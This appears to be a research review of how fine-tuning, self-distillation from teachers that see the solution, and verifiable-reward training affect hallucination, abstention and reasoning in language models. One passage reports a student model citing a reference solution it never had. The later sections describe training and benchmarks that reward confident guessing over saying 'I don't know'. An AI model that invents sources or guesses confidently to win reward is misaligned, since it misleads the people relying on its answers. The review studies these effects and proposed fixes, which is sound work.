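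In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how a model responds to questions it can't answer. They reasoned that a model has trouble learning separate answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can still reduce its training loss by learning the mix of responses such questions tend to get. They therefore expected it to fall back on that mix, which they call a "blind guess", whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

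They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In the first, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, they were half B and half C, while the familiar questions still used all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

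They also used trivia questions, and measured a question's unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers from the original model were wrong. When they relabelled the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model's use of the phrase was unrelated to how familiar the test question was. The choice of which questions to relabel therefore mattered more than the number of labels. This is good evidence for the averaging account, at least for short answers from a small model.

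Later work has found another way that unfamiliar facts cause errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites two findings from 2024. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and, once they have learned them, make more mistakes about facts learned before fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on well-known facts led to better accuracy than fine-tuning on obscure ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

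In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. The main cause seems to be that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. The researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Learning a million places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", lowered the model's accuracy by 39 points. Places named with random codes never lowered it by more than 4 points, although the model learned them just as thoroughly. If the model were simply picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of place should have done similar damage. Holding the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot cut the original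 15-point fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

This doesn't refute Schulman's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly. Schulman's argument is mostly about questions the model could never answer, which is also where Kang and colleagues saw the blind guess. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same training run.

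### Switching between imitation and reward

If a learner can copy its teacher in only some situations, it makes sense to use imitation in those and reward in the others. Weihs and colleagues do this with a method called ADVISOR, which adds a second output to the learner's network and trains it purely by imitation. At each step, they measure the distance d between this output and the teacher's action, then weight the imitation loss by e^(−αd) and the reward loss by 1 − e^(−αd), where α is chosen by the developer.

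In the middle of the corridor, the imitating output assigns 50% to each direction and the teacher chooses right, which gives a distance of 0.69. With α = 4, imitation gets a weight of about 6% and reward gets 94%, so the learner can learn that sticking to one direction earns more reward. Once an end is in view, the imitating output matches the teacher and imitation gets all the weight.

One test of ADVISOR had four doors. The first gave a reward of 1 but needed a ten-digit code, which never changed. Of the other three, one gave 2 and two gave −2, and only the teacher knew which was which. A learner that copied the teacher would pick one of those three at random and lose two-thirds of a point on average, so the learner's best option was to use the code. Training on reward alone scored 0, no doubt because it never found the right code among the 59,049 possibilities. Pure imitation scored −0.59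 and ADVISOR scored 1. Presumably the teacher gives the code to a learner that has chosen the first door, and a code that never changes is easy to copy.

Results in realistic simulated homes were less one-sided. On the task of reaching a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reward alone and 77% for imitation alone. On the task of finding a named object, ADVISOR was well ahead after a tenth of the training, but by the end it succeeded 29.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for reward alone.

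The method's drawback is that it ignores the teacher wherever the learner can't imitate it, which may be nearly everywhere. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots without velocity readings and with noise in the remaining sensors. They found that ADVISOR fell back on ordinary reward training, so the effort of training a teacher was wasted.

### Teachers that a learner can follow

Other methods change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains teacher and learner together and reduces the teacher's reward in states where the learner can't predict its actions. It also adjusts the teacher's actions directly towards the learner's. In one test, the short route to a goal was a path through lava, and the learner couldn't tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, but a teacher trained with the penalty went around the lava,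 and its learner reached the goal every time.

They also trained a drone to avoid pillars. The teachers knew the distance to every pillar, so they could avoid them wherever the camera pointed. The teachers succeeded in over 98% of flights, but learners that imitated ordinary teachers from camera images succeeded in only 5% to 8%. With the new method, the teacher turned the drone to face the way it was flying, and the learner succeeded in 46% of flights. Much of that gain came from network layers that the teacher and learner shared, since a version with shared layers but no pressure on the teacher reached 38%. The pressure mattered more when a robot arm had to open a drawer, where it raised success from 61% to 88%. The teachers in that task learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

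A penalty of this kind makes the teacher more predictable but reduces its reward, and the developer has to decide how to balance the two. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) found that the reduction could be large. In a simulated running task, the penalised teacher earned 963 points, while an ordinary one earned 2,187.

RAIL avoids the penalty by filtering the teacher's input. One network encodes the teacher's observations and another encodes the learner's, both into a common code. Training pushes the codes for the same moment together and the codes for different moments apart, so the code tends to keep only what both the teacher and the learner can see. The teacher learns a policy from reward with the code as its only input, and the learner later runs the same policy on the code computed from its own observations.

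In one test, the agent had to find which of four corners was the target, and only the teacher's observations included the answer. Mammadov and colleagues tried to predict the target from the teacher's code and were right 25.4% of the time, no better than chance. The learner succeeded in every episode, compared with 24% for plain imitation and 37% for the penalty method. When they let the reward training modify the code, it again contained information about the target, and the learner's success rate dropped to 28%.

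Ordinary reward training from the learner's own observations also solved the corner task every time. RAIL did better only in the two harder tasks, for instance reaching 98% against 78% in a game of collecting objects in a 3D room. RAIL deliberately removes the teacher's secret knowledge, so that knowledge can't explain the advantage, which probably comes from a compact input that makes learning easier. The method also needs matched pairs of teacher and learner observations, and it doesn't guarantee that the learner can reproduce everything the teacher does.

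A developer can also withhold information from the teacher. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find as many objects of a given kind as it could in a house within a fixed number of steps. One teacher knew where every object was. The other knew which kinds of room tend to contain what, but not the contents of rooms it hadn't entered, so it had to search. With 400 steps, the fully informed teacher found 99.8% of the objects and its student found 45.0%. The searching teacher found 91.6%, but its student found 58.0%. With 2,000 steps, the students found 65.5% and 72.7% respectively. The teachers also differed in whether they planned one object or one room at a time, so Meher and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference between the students to information.

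In guided policy optimisation, which Li and colleagues propose, the teacher keeps its knowledge but can't get far ahead of the learner. The teacher, called the guider, uses everything it knows to take a small step towards higher reward. The learner copies the guider's updated policy as well as it can, and the guider then resets to the learner's policy.

If the starting policy in the coin game names each box half of the time, one update might raise the guider's probability of naming the correct box to 0.51. The learner can't see where the coin is, so it copies the guider's average behaviour and names "left" with probability 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.504. The guider then resets to 0.504 whatever the coin's position, and this repeats until the learner names "left" every time. Copying a fully trained teacher would have left the learner at 0.7. Li and colleagues prove that with exact resets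 the learner's updates amount to a standard form of reward training. The method therefore finds the listening strategy in TigerDoor, and it would also learn to bluff if the reward favoured bluffing. The benefit is that the noisy learning from reward is done by the guider, which can see the information hidden from the learner.

The practical version of the method only keeps the guider close to the learner instead of resetting it fully. On the simulated robots, this beat ordinary reward training, an informed critic and the methods with ready-made teachers. But the developer has to choose how far ahead of the learner the guider can get. On a hard memory task, the learner's network couldn't retain what it needed, the guider got too far ahead for the learner to follow, and the method did worse than reward training without a guider.

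All of these remedies need a reward signal at some stage. Vuorio and colleagues address the case where there are only demonstrations and a simulator. They infer from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, then compute the best policy for an agent that doesn't know what the expert knew. In the tiger puzzle, computing that policy requires a penalty for listening, which the developer has to estimate because no expert ever listened.

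## Mathematics learned from a copy of the model that has read the solution

In self-distillation, developers train a model (the student) to match a copy of itself (the teacher) that has a worked solution in its prompt, so they don't need human demonstrations or a larger model. Most recent work is on-policy, which means the student (the policy in training) writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. The student therefore gets feedback on situations that arise in its own responses.

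A student model that copies a teacher that has read the solution may learn to skip the search it needs to solve problems itself. The teacher already has the solution, but the student has to find it by trying an approach, reconsidering it and going back. Copying still looks safer in mathematics than in navigation or fruit picking, because the solution can be derived from the problem. A student that could work out the whole solution at once would lose nothing by copying its teacher.

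### What the student learns to match

The student first writes a response to the problem without the solution. The teacher then gets the problem, the solution and the student's response, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training moves the student's own probabilities at that position towards the teacher's. With x for the problem, z for the solution and T for the number of tokens, the loss for one response is

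(1/T) × sum over all positions t of: D(teacher's probabilities given x, z and the tokens before t; student's probabilities given x and the same tokens)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only when they match. D is usually the KL divergence.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is correct. The best policy is the one that writes as much like the copy that has read the solution as it can without reading it, whereas with a right-or-wrong grader it would be the one that answers correctly most often.

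Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the irreducible mismatch from the coin game arises even in mathematics, because most problems have several valid solutions and the student hasn't found any of them when it starts to write.

They also found that their student model began to cite a document it didn't have. In one response it wrote that "the reference solution" disagreed with its calculation, so it rechecked its work. These references steadily increased over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise. Each update pulls the student towards one solution, and if these pulls don't cancel, the student gradually memorises which solution goes with which problem. A simpler explanation for the phrase itself is that a teacher with a reference solution in its prompt will sometimes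 mention it, whatever the solution is, so a student that perfectly matched the teacher's average behaviour would also mention one.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that self-distillation agrees with reward training for one kind of teacher. This ideal teacher starts with the student's own probabilities, makes every correct response more likely by the same factor, and rescales the total to 1. Moving the student towards it is the same as following the policy gradient. The ideal teacher favours all correct responses equally, including those that contain a false start and a correction, but there is no reason to expect this of a copy that has read the solution.

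Adhinarta and colleagues checked how close real teachers come to the ideal. They compared each method's update with the policy gradient on unseen maths problems, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). For four Qwen3 models, all 24 self-distillation variants scored between −0.21 and −0.07, while ordinary reward training on direct responses scored between 0.02 and 0.17. The self-distillation updates had almost no noise, so they consistently pointed away from the policy gradient. The score is a poor guide to final accuracy, though, because some variants with negative scores later made large gains.

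### Fewer doubts and shorter responses

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, attribute the damage to the model expressing doubt less often. They used 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts. They varied what the prompt contained besides the problem and counted how often the model used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". When the prompt contained the full solution, it included the long exploratory reasoning that came before the final write-up.

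| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Only the final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The rate of such words also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens with nothing added to about 5 with the full solution, so shorter responses explain only part of the drop in the total count.

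To see whether this matters for learning, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written without help. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 54.79% to 51.04%. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, accuracy fell to 20.21%. It also fell on MATH500, a much easier test, from 92.19% to 65.52%. Every training response was correct, so wrong answers can't explain these drops. But the solution-guided responses were about a sixth as long, so they left out working as well as expressions of doubt, and this experiment can't separate the effects of the two omissions.

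The next experiments compared on-policy training with SDPO, a published method, to reward training with GRPO. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with the full solution cut AIME 2024 accuracy by about 40%, and accuracy on an easier competition by about 15%. When the teacher got only the final write-up, the drop was smaller, but accuracy still ended below its starting level. Letting the teacher change along with the student made the results worse. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher built from it, which made the student more confident still.

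Kim and colleagues also tried to suppress doubt without a teacher. They trained with GRPO as before, but always gave each of the ten words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct response. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that discouraging these words can damage a model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that self-distillation does damage this way, because it also changes the probabilities of all the other words. Kim and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell less because their list misses many ways of expressing doubt. It might also have fallen less because self-distillation does other harm.

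The doubts appear in the model's working, where "wait" often comes just before a check. A model that never writes "wait" can still end with "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues warn that the training could produce wrong answers with unwarranted confidence, but their experiments measured accuracy and word counts, not the confidence of final answers.

### When models have room to think

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five reasoning models scored lower after being trained this way on a large set of maths problems. The smallest model's score on three competitions fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. The least affected model's score fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

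The most useful control separates the effect of imitating a larger model from the effect of showing that model the solution. When the smallest model learned from a larger one that saw only the problem, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the larger model also saw the solution, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Training responses had the same maximum length in both runs, so the difference must come from showing the larger model the solution.

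In one response that went on to reach the correct answer, Kaur and colleagues found that the informed teacher discouraged the word "but", giving it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the informed larger teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85. With the uninformed teacher, the rate fell only to 3.79.

Training did harm mainly when the models had enough tokens to reconsider their answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the three models that Kaur and colleagues examined did about as well after training as before, or better. With limits above 32,000 tokens, they did only as well as before, or worse. The teachers, which had seen the solution, also wrote short responses but solved more problems. The students learned to write short responses but didn't match the teachers' success. The researchers consider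 these results consistent with suppressed doubt, but don't claim to have shown that it causes the loss.

### Solutions to the wrong problem

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the harm comes from what the teacher knows by giving it a problem and solution from a different dataset. The average score of their five models fell about as much as it did with the real solution. It was 49.6% before training. After training on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, it was 48.6% with the real solution, 48.5% with the unrelated one and 44.6% when the teacher got only the correct final answer.

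These results weaken the uncertainty explanation, at least for this training setup. It predicts that an unrelated solution does little harm, that a bare answer does less harm than a full solution, and that responses get shorter. Instead, the unrelated solution did as much harm as the real one, the bare answer did the most harm, and responses grew by 12% to 25%. For two of the models, the researchers also replaced correct final answers with wrong ones, and accuracy after training was about the same or slightly higher.

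However, it doesn't refute Kim and colleagues. The real solution lowered these models' accuracy by one percentage point on average, so there was little damage to explain. An unrelated solution is also confident, finished prose, and could make the teacher rate expressions of doubt lower without giving it useful information. The solution's relevance did seem to matter when training responses stopped at 256 tokens. In that setting, the real solution raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while the unrelated one lowered it by 0.7.

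The two groups also measured the distance D differently, which could affect how strongly training discourages doubt. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 30% and "so" 70%, while the informed teacher gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. Kim and colleagues weight the disagreement by the student's probabilities, which gives a loss of 1.46. Li, Xue and colleagues weight it by the teacher's, which gives 0.35, and then cap each word's contribution at 0.05, which leaves 0.04. The first version therefore penalizes "wait" far more heavily. When Li, Xue and colleagues switched to weighting by the student's probabilities, one model lost 30.3 points instead of 4.4. But three other reasoning models lost less than before, so the choice of distance can't fully explain the difference in results either.

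A more direct test is to remove the pressure on expressions of doubt and see whether accuracy recovers. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, removed or reduced the loss wherever the student had written a word such as "wait" or "check". The trained models used these words about as often as before, and accuracy didn't improve. But self-distillation had been helping in these runs, where responses were short and direct, so the test doesn't show what would happen in runs where self-distillation does harm.

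### Gains that don't come from the solution

The same kind of control casts doubt on many of the reported benefits. Qwen3 models can think at length before answering or answer directly. In the original recipe, thinking is switched on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher has another advantage besides the solution.

Adhinarta and colleagues separated the effect of the solution from the effect of the teacher's thinking mode in an eight-billion-parameter model. When answering directly, the model scored 19.3% before training. After learning from a thinking teacher, it scored 33.1% if the teacher had the right solution, 33.2% if it had the solution to another problem and 44.6% if it had no solution. With the teacher's thinking turned off, training hardly changed accuracy. The student had apparently learned to think at length in the mode meant for direct answers. It often printed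 the marker that closes a thinking phase, though none was open.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern. When tested with thinking off, students whose teachers lacked the solution scored higher than those whose teachers had it, by 15.2 points for a four-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for an eight-billion-parameter one.

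They also tested the larger model on 35 problems it had failed in 12 attempts. It still solved none without the solution, but was right 58.6% of the time with it. When the informed teacher continued from a student's mistake, it reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% without help. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked informed teachers of three sizes whether an unfinished response contained an error, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty responses. A teacher that has the solution can reach the right answer by starting again from the text in its prompt, without locating the student's mistake, but this is little help to a student who won't have that text.

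The trained model seems to learn something from the solution's content. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on direct responses and tested it with thinking on. It scored 1.3 points higher when its teacher had a polished solution than when the teacher had none, though the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Replacing the solution with one to another problem lowered the score by about two points. These effects are small compared with the gains from thinking mode, but they are evidence against the idea that any text would work equally well.

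### Narrow subjects and new problems

Self-distillation has done better in chemistry. Adhinarta and colleagues raised a model's score on a set of chemistry questions from 41.3% to 77.7% with SDPO, and to 68.9% with GRPO. Kim and colleagues explain such results by task coverage, the range of problems the training has to serve. The 2,400 chemistry questions fall into six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight. The test questions are of the same types, so a student that has learned the routine has less need for doubt.

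After training on chemistry, the model trained with SDPO lost an average of 16.6 points across biology, physics, materials science and tool use, while the one trained with GRPO gained 1.6. Training on biology, physics or materials science with SDPO also lowered average accuracy in the other subjects. In tool use, where earlier work had reported an advantage for self-distillation, accuracy fell from 57.9% to 53.5% with SDPO and rose to 66.3% with GRPO.

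An earlier success in coding came from training and testing on the same 131 problems, with some of the test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues instead set aside half of the problems for testing. On those, an eight-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 points with SDPO and gained 3.7 with GRPO. On held-back test cases for the problems it had trained on, the model gained 18.4 points with SDPO, so it had learned those problems but little that carried over to others.

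Kim and colleagues varied coverage by training on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. SDPO reduced accuracy on unseen competition problems most when the training sets were smallest. Low coverage therefore helps self-distillation only if the model will later face the same kind of problem.

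The evidence is fairly consistent that the responses the student writes during training also matter. Kaur and colleagues tested one model with thinking on after two separate training runs. Its score fell from 59.1% to 53.2% after the run whose responses included long thinking, but stayed at 59.0% after the run without it. Zhang and colleagues saw gains turn into losses in two model families when they switched to training responses with long thinking and kept the teacher and the solutions the same. In both comparisons the teacher scored only the opening part of the longest responses, so length may also have contributed.

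There is less agreement about how much of the solution to reveal. *One Symptom, Three Levers* ranks privileged information by how far it presupposes the solution, and places a full worked solution among the riskiest kinds. Kaur and colleagues also found that a teacher with only the final answer did less harm to long reasoning than one with a full solution. Li, Xue and colleagues found the reverse. In one of the two families that Zhang and colleagues tested, the most complete record of the solution helped most at first and limited the losses when training continued. Revealing less is easy to try, but a developer can't assume that it will help.

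### Telling an agent what it did wrong

An informed teacher can also explain a mistake in words. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to serve airline and retail customers or to shop in a simulated online store. The student agent first attempts each task. An expert model then reviews every step using privileged information, such as the correct actions and the criteria for success, and writes a critique and a corrected action for each wrong step.

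The training example contains the conversation so far, the student's wrong action and a message that the action was incorrect. The student learns to produce the critique followed by the correction. After training, it works without an expert and without being asked to criticise itself.

Across four students and two environments, this beat training on corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The smallest student's success rate on the customer-service tasks rose from 24.5% to 46.6%, compared with 35.9% after training on corrected actions alone. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in every case. The largest student served as its own expert and still improved, from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the shop. Using a student as its own expert is also a form of self-distillation, but here the informed copy writes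 an explanation for the student to learn.

The privileged information clearly helped here. When Zeng and colleagues took it away from the expert, the three smaller students' success rates on the customer-service tasks fell by 12.4, 7.4 and 2.6 percentage points, an average of 7.5.

The likely reason is that a critique can turn hidden information into a lesson the student can use. Suppose an agent changes a booking before checking whether the fare allows changes. A corrected action shows that it should have looked up the fare. A critique also gives the reason, and the agent can consult the airline's rules next time. Zeng and colleagues list acting before collecting enough information among the mistakes that critiques can explain. The all-seeing teachers of the coin game and the corridor could never give this kind of lesson. But Zeng and colleagues report only overall success, so it isn't clear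 how much of the gain came from agents looking things up more often.

### Keeping the teacher from setting the goal

Some repairs keep the teacher's probabilities as the target but change the teacher. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust its internal activity while it scores the student. One adjustment makes it less likely to mention the reference solution, and another makes it more likely to reconsider. Their students were more accurate than those of an ordinary informed teacher, and both behaviors returned to the original model's levels. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues that a student should not fully imitate the teacher, because a perfect copy would lose its own ability to reason. It instead proposes a target that adapts how much of the teacher's guidance the student takes in.

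Other methods use the solution or hint only to decide how strongly to train. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, do this for agents that learn from recordings. Before each step, they show a frozen copy of the model the next recorded action and measure how much this hint raises the probability of the recorded words. If the words have an average probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.8 with it, the hint closes half of the gap to 1. The student's target then lies halfway between the original model's probabilities without the hint and the recorded words. One model trained this way solved 59 of 89 software tasks, as many as with ordinary fine-tuning, and kept more of its other abilities.

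Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to mathematics and combine it with a reward. The correctness of the answer determines whether training makes a token more or less likely, and the informed teacher affects only the size of the change. Training on images and text with this method raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.69 points over the original model. Training also remained stable after plain self-distillation had begun to decline.

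*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic that has read the same solution. The teacher then adjusts the resulting advantages, but only for tokens that training would already reinforce. It multiplies each of these advantages by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which depends on how its own probability for the token compares with the student's.

Suppose a student writes "wait" in a correct response, and the critic had predicted 0.6 at that point, so the advantage is 0.4. Even if the informed teacher assigns "wait" almost no probability, the advantage falls only to 0.32, so training still makes the word more likely, whereas plain self-distillation would make it less likely. The adjustment does bias the update, because it depends on the token being assessed, and the proof that a critic adds no bias assumes no such dependence. The limits on the adjustment keep this bias small.

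Wu and colleagues raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on six maths benchmarks from 49.76% to 53.17%. Reward training with an ordinary critic reached 50.58%, and plain self-distillation fell to 34.80%. Most of the improvement came from the critic. On the four benchmarks used to test each part, giving the critic the solution raised the average from 53.50% to 55.74%, and adding the teacher raised it to 56.28%. Giving the critic and teacher only the final answer lowered it to 54.59%. The critic's larger contribution fits the earlier results on critics and suggests that a worked solution is more useful for predicting whether a student will succeed than for showing it how to write.

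## Questions marked right or wrong against a reference answer

Self-distillation passes the reference solution through a teacher, but developers more often have a program compare the reference answer with the model's final answer and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any training on signals that a computer can check, such as a matching number or a set of tests that code has to pass.

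For a maths problem, the policy writes several responses, each with its working and a final answer in a marked box. The grader checks only the boxed answer, but the reward applies to the whole response, including the working.

### Why a guess never scores less than "I don't know"

Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly (p = 0.3). Answering earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, as in the coin game. Answering earns more on average whenever p is above 0, even at p = 0.01, and the two tie at p = 0.

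The policy doesn't have to know p for this to affect it. Suppose it writes 20 responses: 10 say "I don't know" and 10 are guesses, 3 of them correct. The average reward is 0.15, so each correct guess has an advantage of +0.85, while wrong guesses and "I don't know" responses all have the same advantage, −0.15. The guesses have an average advantage of +0.15 because a few were correct, so the policy becomes more likely to guess and less likely to abstain. If no guess had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect.

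Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never a test-taker's best response under this kind of marking, whatever it believes about the answer. Abstaining always scores 0, while at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct and so has an average score above 0. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a random guess at someone's birthday is right one time in 365. The proof assumes that the grader would accept some answer, so it doesn't cover questions with no acceptable answer.

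### Benchmarks that favour the model that guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, focus mainly on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A reward adjusts a model's parameters during training, whereas a benchmark score has an indirect influence, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores. They may therefore drop a change that makes a model more honest but less accurate. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates this selection from the training reward and points out that a benchmark affects the reward only when developers also train on its questions.

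WildBench is the only test in the benchmark survey mentioned earlier that gives any credit for uncertainty, and even that credit is doubtful. In WildBench, a language model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could easily score below a confident mistake.

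Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all the questions, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

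They then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had evidently known at least as much as o4-mini, and had been less accurate only because it declined to answer some questions. It was mostly right to decline. The instruction led it to answer another 62% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was correct.

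The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. If each error loses L points, answering scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if L = 1, 75% if L = 3, and 90% if L = 9. At p = 0.3 and L = 1, answering scores −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. Giving L/(1 + L) points for each abstention creates the same incentive without deductions, and the experiment used this version.

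In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. When the question stated no scoring rule, the check reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the check raised every model's score, by between 0.03 and 0.12 points per question.

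Stating the rule in the question helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also adjusted to the size of the penalty, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

The check also came out ahead by one or two points when the stated penalty was zero, but that result isn't evidence about abstention, because Kalai and colleagues changed the check for that condition so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. Since they trained no models, the experiment is relevant to which models and methods developers would select, but it didn't test what a reward does to a model.

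Newer models still face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its average score was 0.57, slightly below its predecessor's but within the margin of error. Wrong answers must therefore have increased by about as much as correct ones, although accuracy alone would have shown a clear improvement.

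Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had already shown a similar split. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. However, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. All of these scores are for finished products, and many differences in training could explain them.

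### What happens to refusals when every training problem has an answer

Models learn to do some guessing before any grader marks their answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none, provided its probabilities are well calibrated. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle remove the habit of guessing, but RLVR seems to strengthen it.

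The most direct evidence is in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025). They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems with reference answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and 246 competition problems edited to make them unsolvable.

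OpenAI's o3-mini edited the problems, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The edited version no longer says the numbers start at 1, so many answers fit. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

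Refusals fell in all four models, by more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. However, the reward reduced a habit that was already weak. Averaged over the three test sets, each model declined at most about 20% of the questions before training.

The training set contained no unanswerable problems, so the reward can't have directly taught the models to answer them. In training, the models never received a reward for declining to answer, but sometimes received a reward of 1 for answering. They learned to always answer solvable maths problems and carried this over to unsolvable ones and questions about aliens.

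Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones. The grader gave 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else on the edited problems, but declining still earned 0 on the other 90%. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Edited competition problems |
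|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
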